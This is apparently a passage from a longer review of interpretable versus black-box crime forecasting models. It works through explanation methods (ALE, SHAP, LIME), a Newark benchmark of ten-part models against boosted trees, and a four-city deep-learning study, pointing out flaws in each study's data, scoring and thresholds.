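Wheeler and Steenbeek explained their forest with post-hoc summaries, some of which describe the model's average behaviour across the city. *Visualizing predictor effects using accumulated local effect (ALE) plots* (Circo, 2026) explains one kind of average effect curve using car crashes in Brooklyn. To draw the curve for distance to a bus stop, a program sorts the cells by distance and divides them into narrow bands. Within each band, it changes only the distance, from one edge of the band to the other, and records the average change in the forecast, then adds up these changes across the bands. If moving from 400 to 200 feet adds 0.1 crashes and moving from 200 feet to the stop adds 0.4, the curve is 0.5 higher at the stop than at 400 feet. The narrow bands keep the program from testing combinations that do not exist, such as a tiny house with ten rooms.

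In Brooklyn, the forecast fell fairly steadily with distance from bus stops until the effect disappeared at around 1,000 feet. RTM's steps cannot reproduce this slope. The Dallas curves were not straight lines either, and Wheeler and Steenbeek found that the factors associated with robbery varied across the city.

A ranked list of inputs is simpler to read than a set of curves, but it can mislead when one factor is split across several inputs. In Circo's list, distance to a pedestrian crossing ranks first, with 27 percent of the total importance. The crash record is split into seven earlier periods, none with more than 6 percent, but together they account for 31 percent. Someone who read only the top line would conclude that crossings mattered more than the crash record.

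Other summaries explain the forecast for one cell. Wheeler and Steenbeek give a hypothetical example of a location with 5 predicted crimes. The distance to the nearest liquor store contributes 3.6 of them, the poverty rate 1.3 and everything else 0.1. The most common way to calculate such shares in crime forecasting is SHAP, which adapts a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game among its players. SHAP starts from the average forecast for all cells, then takes one cell's inputs into account one at a time and records how much each changes the expected forecast. These changes depend on the order of the inputs, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

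Suppose an invented model forecasts 5 robberies for any cell near both a liquor store and a bus stop, and none for all others. One cell in five is near a liquor store, four in five are near a bus stop, and the two are unrelated. Then 16 percent of cells are near both, and the average forecast is 0.8. Among cells near a liquor store the average is 4, and among cells near a bus stop it is 1. For a cell near both, the calculation is:

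| Order | Liquor store adds | Bus stop adds |
|---|---|---|
| Liquor store first | 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Bus stop first | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Average | 3.6 | 0.6 |

The starting value and the two shares add up to the forecast: 0.8 + 3.6 + 0.6 = 5. The forecast depends equally on the liquor store and the bus stop, but the liquor store's share is six times larger because most cells are near a bus stop, so knowing that this one is too changes the forecast little.

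LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of the cell, runs the model on them, and fits a small regression that gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In the invented city, removing either the liquor store or the bus stop takes the forecast from 5 to 0. If LIME counts only copies that differ from the original in one feature, it gives each of the two a coefficient of 5. Both methods describe the model correctly, but their results would support different choices about what to inspect.

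### Why the liquor store may not be the cause

The 3.6 in Wheeler and Steenbeek's example describes how the model reached its forecast, and closing the store would not necessarily prevent 3.6 robberies. Liquor stores tend to open on busy commercial streets, which might have just as many robberies without them. Changing the distance in the data would lower the forecast regardless of what happened on the street. Wheeler and Steenbeek warn against inferring a cause from these inputs, and their coordinates-only forest supports the warning. If location can stand in for nearly all the other inputs, the part of the forecast attributed to a liquor store may partly reflect where the store is.

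The warning applies to readable models too. A relative risk of 2.5 for bars compares cells near bars with otherwise similar cells farther away. Using it to estimate what would happen if a bar closed requires much stricter assumptions, which studies of crime and place rarely meet. So a person who can follow every step of RTM knows why the forecast is high but may still be wrong about why the robberies happen.

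Wheeler and Steenbeek are less cautious when they suggest that their models allow forecasts for "what-if" scenarios, because predicting what would happen if a store closed requires the causal reading that they rule out. Wheeler concedes that the breakdowns are superficial as causal explanations, but doubts that police departments could get much better evidence for forecasts of this kind. That seems a fair defence if analysts use the breakdowns only to decide where to look first, but the breakdowns would be a poor basis for revoking a liquor licence.

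### Berk and Rudin on black boxes

In *Algorithmic criminology*, the criminologist Richard Berk (2013) defends black-box models. He argues that a conventional regression describes how crime comes about only if its equation is right, and that criminologists' causal models contain "far too many untestable assumptions of convenience". On this view, a readable coefficient explains much less than it appears to. Machine learning assumes only that old and new cases come from the same process, and it looks for whatever pattern forecasts best on data held back for testing. Its inputs can work like longitude and latitude, locating a case among similar cases, and nobody needs to know what they measure. Berk adds that users can specify how much worse a missed crime is than a false alarm, though logistic regression also allows this.

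Cynthia Rudin (2019), a computer scientist at Duke University, takes the opposite position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. Rudin mainly argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. If a simple summary agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and users cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin also denies that accuracy usually requires a black box. When the inputs are meaningful columns in a table, careful work often produces a readable model that forecasts about as well. Rudin would therefore put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use a black box where the stakes are high.

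Berk and Rudin both accept accuracy on new data as a test, and both draw mainly on forecasts about people, such as who will be arrested again after release. They disagree over how much accuracy a readable model gives up and whether a summary of an unreadable model can make up for not being able to read it. On accuracy, the Dallas results partly support each of them. RTM was far less accurate than the forest, which is the kind of gap Berk's argument depends on. But a plain count came close to the forest, and no model is easier to read than a count. Berk could reply that a count offers no understanding, so its readability only lets the city check the arithmetic. Being able to check it would still help a resident who wants to know why officers keep coming to one street.

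### Two explanations of the same burglary forecast

*Artificial Intelligence in Crime Prediction*, a survey, reports that explanation methods are still uncommon in this field and predicts that they will increase trust in forecasts. Researchers who use one mostly choose SHAP, as Chen, Bowers and Cheng did in *The impacts of specific place visitations on theft patterns*, a study of Greater London. It is unclear whether another method would have given the same answer.

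Khalfa, Theinert and Hardyns (2025), in *Comparing XAI techniques for interpreting short-term burglary predictions at micro-places*, trained a boosted-tree model on data from Ghent from 2014 to 2018 to forecast weekly burglary hot spots. Its 76 inputs included earlier burglaries at or near the same address, features of the surroundings, measures of the population, and season. They then applied several explanation methods to the model. The methods broadly agreed on which inputs mattered across the city, and buildings and land use were the most consistent predictors. The methods often disagreed about individual forecasts, especially SHAP and LIME.

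The agreement on citywide rankings supports a modest version of Berk's position, that a researcher can learn something general from a model nobody can read in full. The rankings could still be wrong, since several methods can share an error. The divergence over individual forecasts favours Rudin and is more serious for policing, because officers go to particular cells. Given the same model and the same forecast, a department using SHAP might send an inspector to the liquor store, while one using LIME might look at the bus stop. Khalfa and colleagues urge care in choosing a method. But the example of the invented city suggests that care may not be enough, because SHAP and LIME can disagree even when both are working correctly. A department would have to decide what question it wants answered before choosing between them, and an officer who sees only a list of reasons on a screen cannot tell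 which question that was.

A short regression avoids this problem, but the Dallas comparison did not fully test that option. RTM used features of places and demographic data but no count of past robberies, while the baseline used only that count. A ten-term regression with both kinds of data would be just as readable as RTM and might have closed much of the gap with the forest. The 2026 Newark benchmark comes closer to testing this.

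## Newark, 2026: models of ten parts against boosted trees

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana fitted a regression of that kind in Newark and compared it with seven other models. Each model estimated whether a cell would have at least one crime in a given month between 2020 and 2023. They repeated the comparison for robbery, burglary, theft, vehicle theft, and aggravated assault and homicide combined. The inputs were recent crime in and around the cell, the kinds of place in it, census figures and the weather.

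Three of the eight models are standard in crime analysis: KDE, RTM and a prior-count baseline that averages each cell's own crimes over the past six months. The two large models are XGBoost with 500 trees and an explainable boosting machine, which has a separate curve for every input. The other three are a lasso regression, a scorecard and a list of rules, each with at most ten parts, roughly as many as Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana think an untrained person can keep in mind.

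### Criteria for an interpretable model

The benchmark tests interpretability using definitions from *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019). A model is sparse if it has few parts, simulatable if a person can work through all of it, and modular if its parts make sense separately.

A model can meet one criterion and fail another. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia with 46 inputs, probably too many for anyone to work through. But its modular form let researchers examine each input separately, and they noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma had survived more often because they all received aggressive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have turned away people who needed that care.

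By these criteria, XGBoost is not sparse, simulatable or modular. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana fault the explainable boosting machine only for its size, which seems generous because Murdoch and colleagues think people can generally simulate a model only if it has few inputs. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) distinguish fully interpretable models, whose entire calculation a person can understand, from partially interpretable ones. The explainable boosting machine fits better among the partially interpretable models.

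### How the four readable models work

The lasso is a logistic regression with the same kind of penalty that RTM uses to drop inputs. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana set the penalty high enough to leave no more than ten. For assault and homicide, eight inputs kept a weight:

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recent crime in the surrounding area | 0.314 |
| Female householders | 0.201 |
| Recent crime in adjoining cells | 0.093 |
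| Median earnings | 0.092 |
| Born in US | 0.071 |
| Single householders | 0.068 |
| Median age of women | 0.062 |
| Grocers and other retail | 0.058 |

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana call the US-born share the most important input, but its weight is less than a quarter of the weight on crime in the surrounding area. Anyone who reads the table can catch that mistake. The model's two crime inputs both leave out past crime in the cell itself.

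A scorecard gives whole-number points for each input. Rounding the weights of a lasso to get these points works badly. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) give the example of weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Half the inputs disappear and the other three get equal points. Even before rounding, the lasso penalty has pulled the weights away from the values that fit best.

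Their program, FasterRisk, first searches for a small set of inputs that fits well without that penalty. It adds one input at a time and keeps several candidates at each step. It then collects other small sets that fit almost as well. Finally, it multiplies the weights by many constants before rounding them, and keeps the whole-number versions that lose the least accuracy. For example, doubling weights of 0.5 and 1.5 gives 1 and 3, with no rounding error. The user can choose among several scorecards, each with a table that converts points to risk.

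The rule list comes from SIRUS, a method that Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019) designed to produce lists that are stable as well as short. It grows a random forest whose trees can split an input only at a few fixed values, typically the nine that divide the data into tenths. The same rules therefore recur in many trees. SIRUS keeps the most frequent ones and averages their forecasts. One of the Newark rules gives a risk of 3.4 percent to cells with little recent crime around them and 22.9 percent to the rest. In a test on the survival of Titanic passengers, seven rules reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.87 for a full forest. When Bénard and colleagues refitted the list on different parts of the data, on average five or six of the seven rules stayed the same.

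An explainable boosting machine replaces each weight with a curve, so risk can rise steeply over one range of an input and stay flat over another. *InterpretML* (2019) explains that the program boosts trees on one input at a time, in rotation and in very small steps, so that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. It can also add terms for pairs of inputs. To make a forecast, it reads each curve at the cell's value, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability as in logistic regression.

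*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a paper on ground movement, works through an example with two inputs. Their curves contribute −0.36 and 0.13, and the term for the pair contributes 0.25. The paper gives the total as −0.02, for a probability of 49.5 percent and a forecast of "no". The correct total is +0.02, which makes the probability 50.5 percent and the forecast "yes". A reader would have had little chance of finding such an error in a model with 500 trees.

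### Small gaps in AUC

| AUC | Assault and homicide | Burglary | Robbery | Theft | Vehicle theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Lasso, up to ten weights | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Scorecard | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Rule list | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| KDE | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
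| RTM | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Moving average | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is limited. The lasso results support this conclusion, since the lasso is never more than two points behind the best model. The rule list results support it less, because the rule list trails by four points for assault and seven for theft.

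Explainable boosting did at least as well as XGBoost for every crime, so giving each input its own curve did not reduce accuracy. The small losses came from cutting the model to ten parts. This fits the view of Rudin and colleagues, who see no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability but expect extremely small models to lose some accuracy.

The methods might rank differently in another city. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets from many fields in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Explainable boosting was among the best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes, which is the task in Newark.

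The KDE row is not really a test of smoothed crime maps. The regression behind it also includes the moving average and a separate constant for each census tract, and for assault and homicide the weight on the smoothed map is slightly negative. Most of the 0.80 must therefore come from the tract constants, which in effect record how much crime each neighbourhood usually has. The benchmark counts this model as sparse, but its published fit statistics imply about 90 coefficients. (The AIC, a standard measure of fit, equals the deviance plus twice the number of coefficients, and here the two differ by 180.)

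The moving average is a weak baseline for the rarer crimes because most cells had no assault in the past six months, so their averages tie at zero. For vehicle theft, which occurred in 23 percent of cell-months, it scored 0.84, within two points of the lasso. A count over several years would break many of the ties for other crimes, and the Portland regressions gave substantial weight to calls almost two years old. Without a longer count, the benchmark doesn't measure how much a ten-part model adds to the best list an analyst could make in a spreadsheet, which was the most important comparison in Dallas.

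RTM ranked seventh for four of the crimes and last for vehicle theft. This was a simplified version that used only the presence or absence of each kind of place in a cell and ignored distances to places outside it.

### One question that scores 0.76

Much of the AUC in the table comes from cells that are easy to classify. One of the rules for assault and homicide divides the training data in half by median age. Only 0.4 percent of the cell-months in the lower half had one of these crimes, compared with 18 percent in the upper half. A model that used only this split would flag 98 percent of the cell-months with these crimes and correctly rule out 55 percent of those without. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two shares, here about 0.76. The best model in the benchmark is only ten points higher.

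Rudin and colleagues describe a similar problem in fertility medicine, where obvious cases inflated the AUC of a black-box model. In Newark, residents and officers presumably know which half of the map is quiet, and they need help with the other half.

Median age is also a strange input to be so powerful, and four of the rules suggest that something is wrong with the census data:

| Input | Risk below the cut-off | Risk at or above it |
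|---|---|---|
| Median age of women | 1.85% | 20.4% |
| Female householders | 1.86% | 20.4% |
| Median age | 1.86% | 20.4% |
| Median earnings | 1.96% | 20.3% |

Each of the four rules puts 60 percent of the cell-months below the cut-off, and the risks are almost identical. This would be a surprising coincidence unless the rules select nearly the same cells. But there is no obvious reason why places with older residents should also have higher earnings and more female householders.

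The cause may be that Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana divided the census figures among the cells by area, which is reasonable for a count of people but not for a median. If they divided medians this way too, a cell that covers a tenth of a census area with a median age of 35 would get a median age of 3.5. All four inputs would then mostly measure the share of a census area that one cell covers, which is largest where census areas are small and people live close together. This would also explain why higher earnings raise the forecast in the lasso. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana instead read the rules as evidence that risk jumps at certain ages.

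The explanation is a guess, but the rule list is short enough for readers to see the problem. The forecasts could still be useful, since population density may predict assault well. But an organiser who took the labels literally would draw the wrong conclusions about older residents.

Even with correct data, overlapping inputs make a readable model harder to interpret. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that if two inputs carry the same information, a model can use either one and forecast equally well. In their simulation, replacing an input that directly affected the outcome with a related one raised the error only from 0.528 to 0.539. The lasso and the scorecard use "Born in US" and the rule list does not, but this difference may therefore be weak evidence about Newark.

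### What the gap means for patrols

To imitate a limited budget, Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana also flagged the 10 percent of cell-months with the highest forecasts. The test data for assault and homicide contain 716 cell-months with crime, so the recall figures translate into approximate counts:

| 10 percent flagged | Recall | Precision | Cell-months with crime found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting | 0.39 | 0.36 | 279 |
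| XGBoost | 0.37 | 0.34 | 265 |
| Lasso | 0.33 | 0.30 | 236 |
| KDE with tract constants | 0.32 | 0.29 | 229 |
| Scorecard | 0.31 | 0.28 | 222 |
| Rule list | 0.31 | 0.28 | 222 |
| RTM | 0.28 | 0.26 | 200 |
| Moving average | 0.19 | 0.17 | 136 |

The lasso's AUC was two points lower than explainable boosting's, and it found 43 fewer cell-months with an assault or homicide, a drop of 15 percent. In the full data, about 76 cells have an assault or homicide in an average month. At these rates, explainable boosting would find about 30 of them and the lasso about 25. Missing five more cells a month is a modest loss for a model that fits on an index card, but it is larger than the difference in AUC suggests. With either model, most of the flagged cells would have no assault or homicide that month.

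The smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. With 716 positive cases, a recall near 0.35 has a standard error of almost two percentage points, which is too large to tell the lasso, the KDE regression, the scorecard and the rule list apart.

The rule list also produces ties at the top of the ranking, because it gives every cell above all the cut-offs its highest forecast, about 20 percent. The threshold for the top tenth was 20 percent, so at least a tenth of the cell-months apparently tied for first place. A force without enough officers to patrol all the tied cells would have to choose among them in some other way.

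Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana report a second threshold for each model, chosen to maximise the sum of recall and the share of cells without crime that the model correctly left unflagged. At these thresholds, the lasso found 92 percent of the cell-months with crime, XGBoost 91 percent and explainable boosting 85 percent. The published rates imply that the lasso also flagged the largest area, about 42 percent of the map, compared with 40 percent for XGBoost and 33 percent for explainable boosting. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana take the lasso's higher recall as a sign that ten coefficients can detect more crime than thousands of trees, but the models did not flag equal areas, and no police force could patrol 42 percent of a city as a hot spot.

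Between these two thresholds, the PAI of explainable boosting rises as the list gets shorter, as it did in the invented city:

| Share of cell-months flagged | Share of crime captured | PAI |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 85% | 2.57 |
| 10% | 39% | 3.92 |

At still higher thresholds, the PAI of some models in the benchmark rises to about 30, while recall falls towards zero. The PEI, which compares a forecast with the best possible one of the same size, instead drops from 0.85 to 0.39, because a perfect forecast could have captured all the crime with either number of cells.

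Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana say their PAI is based on the number of crimes. But at the 10 percent threshold, each of the eight PAIs is ten times the corresponding recall, after rounding. This suggests that the PAI is based instead on the number of cells with crime, so a cell with three assaults would count the same as a cell with one.

### Scoring a cell by hand

The published scorecard for assault and homicide has eight lines:

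| Line on the card | Points |
|---|---|
| Born in US | 1 |
| Single householder | 1 |
| Automobile repair service | 1 |
| Recent crime in the surrounding area | 1 |
| Recent crime in adjoining cells | 1 |
| Census tract 34013001900 | 2 |
| Cell number 42 | 5 |
| Cell number 766 | 5 |

A second table converts the total to a risk:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
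| Risk | 27.6% | 38.2% | 50.0% | 61.8% | 72.4% | 80.9% | 87.3% |

Suppose a cell has many US-born residents, many single householders, a car repair shop and a lot of recent crime in the surrounding area, but little in the adjoining cells. It gets four points, for a risk of 72.4 percent. The calculation takes a few seconds, and a resident can see what would change the risk. Without the repair shop, for example, it would be 61.8 percent.

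But the card does not define "many", so two careful people could score the same cell differently. Liu and colleagues generally turn inputs into yes-or-no questions first, such as whether a patient is at least 60. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana express their census inputs as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below average, and give no cut-off for earning a point. They may have multiplied the points by the z-scores, since the top tenth of cell-months began at a risk of 0.83, which no whole number of points produces. By that method, if the invented cell has values of 0.8 for US-born residents, 0.6 for single householders and 0.5 for crime in the surrounding area, plus one point for the repair shop, its score is 2.9 and its risk is about 61 percent.

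The predicted risks are also far too high. The card gives a cell with no points a 27.6 percent risk, although only about 9 percent of all cell-months had an assault or homicide. Of the cell-months it rated at about 83 percent or more, 28 percent had one. The lasso has the same fault, since its intercept of −0.421 gives a 40 percent risk to a cell with zero on every input. This is probably because Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana gave extra weight to the cell-months with crime during training, a common way to handle rare events, though they do not mention doing so. The weighting need not harm the ranking, but an organiser who reads "72 percent" will expect an assault in about three months out of four. The card would be less misleading if it showed how often cells with each score actually had a crime.

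Cells 42 and 766 get five points each for their location alone, enough for a risk of 81 percent. The card has no line for a cell's own recent crime, so if cell 42 went a year without an assault, its score would stay the same until someone refitted the model. The card also gives no reason for the five points. Lawyers' offices predict some crimes well, but Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana left them out of the inputs because organisers could not act on them. A cell number explains even less, although it does tell an organiser where to look.

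The points for US-born residents and single householders raise a street's score because of who lives there. One of these points adds as much as a car repair shop. It is unclear what "Born in US" measures, because the study's list of variables pairs the project's code for it with a description of employed people. Rudin and colleagues argue that an interpretable model does not create trust but lets people decide whether to trust it. A Newark resident who read this card would have good reasons not to trust it, most of which they could not have seen in an XGBoost model.

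### Extra cells and a probable random split

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana report 555 cells, which should give 26,640 rows over 48 months. They give the initial total as 117,660, which equals 555 cells times four years of 53 weeks. But the training and test sets together have 39,456 rows, exactly 822 cells times 48 months. The card also has a cell numbered 766, which suggests that the grid has more than 555 cells.

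The other 267 cells may lie on or beyond the city's edge, or in places where nobody lives. If they rarely or never had a recorded crime, they would add to the easy cases that raise every model's AUC. This is unclear from the published account.

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana also do not explain how they divided the data into 80 percent for training and 20 percent for testing, but the split was almost certainly random. A split by date would normally put whole months in each set, so the number of training rows would be a multiple of 822, the number of rows per month. The training set has 31,565 rows, which is 38.4 months' worth and 80 percent of the total to the nearest row.

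With a random split, a model tested on a cell in June 2021 was probably trained on the same cell in most of the months before and after. That is closer to filling gaps in a table than to forecasting. Portland's contestants had no data from later months.

The scores are probably too high for all eight models, and those of the large models may be the most inflated. Census figures stay the same for a whole year, so boosted trees can use them to identify a cell and fit its crime level for that year. A model with eight weights can do this much less. The gap between the lasso and the boosted models might therefore shrink in a true forecast, but the published results don't show whether it would. Training on 2020 to 2022 and testing on 2023 would be a simple check. In London, the choice of test year affected accuracy more than the size of the tree did, so a gap of two points could easily change in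 another year.

### The intended users

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana designed the benchmark for community organisers, small public bodies and associations as well as police forces. They prefer AUC because they want the models to inform local programmes more than to direct patrols. Both have worked for a possible user, the Newark Public Safety Collaborative, a Rutgers University project that shares crime analysis with community groups. Gimenez-Santana directs it, and Tissandier's *CV* lists a position as its research manager.

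The Collaborative's documented work relies on RTM. Rutgers School of Criminal Justice's *Data-Informed Community Engagement* describes how its staff run RTM in the RTMDx software and share the results with groups that can act on them. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Reimagining Justice with Data-Informed Community Engagement* adds that community meetings open with a discussion of crime trends and RTM maps. The Collaborative has also put RTM maps online for residents, according to its *Newsletter #33*. None of these accounts mentions the scorecard, the rule list or the ten-part lasso, so the benchmark is evidence only of how well such models rank cells, not of what organisers do with them.

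The benchmark ranks RTM, the Collaborative's main method, near the bottom, which makes it hard to accuse the Collaborative's own researchers of favouritism. Rutgers-Newark's *Newark Public Safety Collaborative Awarded $3 Million Federal Grant* says that the Collaborative looks for abandoned buildings, vacant lots and poor lighting, all of which a city can fix. The scorecard includes only one kind of place, car repair shops, and the lasso selects only grocers and other retail. Organisers may need places to work on more than they need a ranking, and could reasonably accept RTM's lower accuracy to get a longer list of them.

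They would still need to test whether the work reduces crime. Gimenez-Santana, Tissandier and colleagues tested this for about 1,500 streetlights that Newark replaced with brighter LED fixtures. According to the abstract on Tissandier's *Publications* page, violent crime outdoors at night fell by about half in the first six months, and then the effect disappeared.

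## Deep learning for the next twelve hours in four American cities

Newark's short models came close to boosted trees in forecasts of a whole month. Black-box models might have a larger advantage over shorter periods, when risk depends on the hour, how many people are about and what happened nearby the day before. Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025) provide some of the strongest recent evidence for this in *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*. They forecast crime 12 hours ahead in Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia, using police records, census figures and mobile phone data from 2019 to 2023.

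The models predict whether a cell of 0.2 square kilometres, about 450 metres on a side, will have at least one burglary, vehicle theft, assault, robbery or homicide. The researchers chose these crimes because victims are fairly likely to report them. They trained the models on the first 90 percent of the period and tested them on the rest, roughly the second half of 2023. Testing on later data is better than using a random split, as the Newark study probably did.

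Very few of the small cells had a crime in any given 12 hours. The average share was 2.0 percent in Baltimore, 1.6 percent in Philadelphia, 1.0 percent in Chicago and 0.6 percent in Los Angeles.

### Forecasting the next frame of a video

The main model is a ConvLSTM, a neural network first designed to forecast rain from a series of radar images. It treats the city as a video in which each frame covers 12 hours. A frame consists of 39 maps on the same grid. One shows which cells had a crime, and 26 show census figures such as income, age, education, marital status and race. The other 12 come from Advan, a company that uses mobile phone data to estimate visits to shops, restaurants and other places. Eleven of these each show the number of visits to one kind of place, and the twelfth shows how varied the places in each cell are.

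The network takes a window of 16 by 16 cells and goes through either the last 28 frames (14 days) or the last four (two days). For every cell it keeps a set of running values, called its memory. At each new frame, it combines the maps for the cell and its eight neighbours with its own output from the frame before. From these it calculates what to add to the memory and how much of the old memory to keep:

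new memory = f × old memory + i × new information

Both f and i lie between 0 and 1. If the old memory is 0.8, the new information is 0.6, f is 0.9 and i is 0.5, the new memory is 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02. If f stayed at 0.9 and no new information arrived, a memory would shrink to about 5 percent of its value over 28 frames. But the network recalculates f for every cell and frame, so it can keep information about some events longer than others. Each step also takes in the neighbouring cells, so an assault can affect forecasts for cells farther away over successive frames.

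The network applies three such layers in sequence, and a final step turns their output into a number between 0 and 1 for each cell. Based on the published settings, the network appears to have about 180,000 weights, too many for a person to follow the whole calculation behind a forecast.

### High recall and low precision

With all five crimes combined, the ConvLSTM's recall was above 0.65 in every city, while logistic regression and a random forest were both below 0.30. A plain LSTM has the same kind of memory but does not use the arrangement of cells on the map. Its recall was nearly as high as the ConvLSTM's, but it had about ten times as many weights.

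The ConvLSTM's precision was below 10 percent in all four cities, so more than nine in ten flagged cells had no crime in the next 12 hours. The regression's precision was only slightly lower. No model could achieve very high precision, because even always predicting crime in a cell would be right half the time only if the cell had crime in about 365 of the year's 730 12-hour periods.

Albors Zumel and colleagues do not report how many cells the models flagged, but the other figures give a rough minimum:

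share of cells flagged = share of cells with crime × recall / precision

For Baltimore, this is at least 2.0 × 0.65 / 0.10, or 13 percent of the city every 12 hours. The researchers write that their models would let police predict "practically all actual offenses", which is an overstatement given a recall of 0.65. They do not recommend using the forecasts to allocate patrols, and warn that doing so could lead to unjustified overpolicing.

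### A score that counts near misses

Albors Zumel and colleagues also calculated a looser score, which also counts a forecast as correct if a crime occurred in a cell touching the flagged one. They justify this by arguing that an officer could walk to the middle of a neighbouring cell in five to eight minutes, and that police data often blur the exact location of a crime. Precision rises to about 50 percent by this score.

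The looser score raises precision and recall more than its description suggests. Suppose a city has two robberies, and a model flags the cell with the first one and all eight cells around it, but misses the second. Ordinary precision is 1 in 9, or 11 percent, and ordinary recall is 1 in 2, or 50 percent. The looser score counts all nine flagged cells as correct, so precision is 100 percent. It also counts the eight near misses as crimes found, so recall is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent. Because one robbery can count nine times, the score most favors models that flag large blocks of cells.

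Counting crimes in neighboring cells also raises the hit rate expected by chance. If 2 percent of cells had a crime and these cells were scattered at random, a randomly flagged cell would have a crime in it or next to it about 17 percent of the time. The network's 50 percent should therefore be compared with 17 percent rather than 2. It is still well above 17 percent, so the network does find active areas.

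A student thesis, *Predição de crimes violentos contra o patrimônio em Maceió e Arapiraca* (2026), repeated the method with records of violent property crime from two Brazilian cities. It measures success by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The network's F1 score was below 0.05 when predictions had to match the exact cell, and rose to 0.24 in Maceió and 0.21 in Arapiraca when near misses counted. The thesis concludes that the network learned which neighbourhoods were risky even when it missed the exact cell. That may be right, but part of the rise probably comes from the looser scoring, and the thesis doesn't compare the network with a simpler model.

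### The cut-off at 0.5

All the models in the four-city study flagged a cell when its estimated probability of crime exceeded 0.5. This threshold usually puts regression at a disadvantage when crimes are rare. If only 2 percent of cells have a crime, an ordinary regression rarely estimates a risk above 50 percent for any cell, so it flags almost none, even if it ranks the cells well.

To guard against this, Albors Zumel and colleagues gave extra weight to crimes when training the regression and the forest, so that in Baltimore one cell with a crime counted as much as 48 cells without one. This multiplies the estimated odds by about 48, which turns an average risk of 2 percent into about 50 percent. A weighted regression should therefore flag every cell with an above-average risk. Crime is so concentrated that those cells should contain most of it, so a recall below 0.30 is surprisingly low.

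Overfitting is one possible reason. Even if the regression used only each cell's own data, it had 1,092 coefficients (39 inputs over 28 frames). If it used the whole window, it had almost 280,000 inputs and only 12,546 windows to learn from. A model with that many inputs can fit its training data almost perfectly, and the extra weight on crimes then makes little difference. The same can happen in a forest whose trees grow until every leaf contains only one kind of case.

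The regression in this study was not interpretable. It had at least a hundred times as many coefficients as the regressions in Newark, and many were redundant because the census figures are the same in all 28 frames. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against short regressions. The researchers also tuned the network much more than the other models. They tried different numbers of layers, filter sizes and learning rates for the network, but list only one setting for the regression.

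The network's probabilities were also inaccurate. Fewer than one in ten of the cells it scored above 0.5 had a crime, when more than half should have. Extra weight on crimes in training could explain this, but the published settings list none for the network, so the reason is unclear. In effect, a cut-off of 0.5 was lenient for the network and strict for the other two models.

The network must have flagged more than twice as many cells as the regression, since its recall was more than twice as high at a similar precision. An invented city with 1,000 cells, 20 of which have a crime, shows how much this can matter. The first two columns use scores in line with the published ones, and the third assumes that the network's precision rises to 10 percent when it flags only its top 70 cells:

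| | Regression, cut at 0.5 | Network, cut at 0.5 | Network, top 70 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells flagged | 70 | 175 | 70 |
| Flagged cells with crime | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| Recall | 25% | 70% | 35% |
| Precision | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The network's lead in recall falls from 45 points to 10 once both models flag the same area.

Some of the gap probably does come from how well the models rank cells. A shorter list should be more precise, because it contains only the riskiest cells, yet the regression's short list was slightly less precise than the network's long one. But when Albors Zumel and colleagues raised the network's cut-off, recall fell sharply and precision barely improved. The cells it rated highest were not much more likely to have a crime than the other flagged cells, so the network's lead may be modest on a list short enough to patrol. They report no AUC, which would have measured how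 well each model ranks cells overall. They also tried no cut-offs below 0.5, where the regression would have flagged more cells.

Other researchers have avoided the problem by having every model flag the same number of cells. *An Event-centric Framework for Predicting Crime Hotspots with Flexible Time Intervals* (2024) compares each model's ten highest-ranked cells with the ten that turned out to have the most crime. Its deep model scored 34 percent higher than the next best. However, the rival models were trained on six-hour periods and then had to forecast 24-hour ones, which weakens the comparison.

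### The missing baselines

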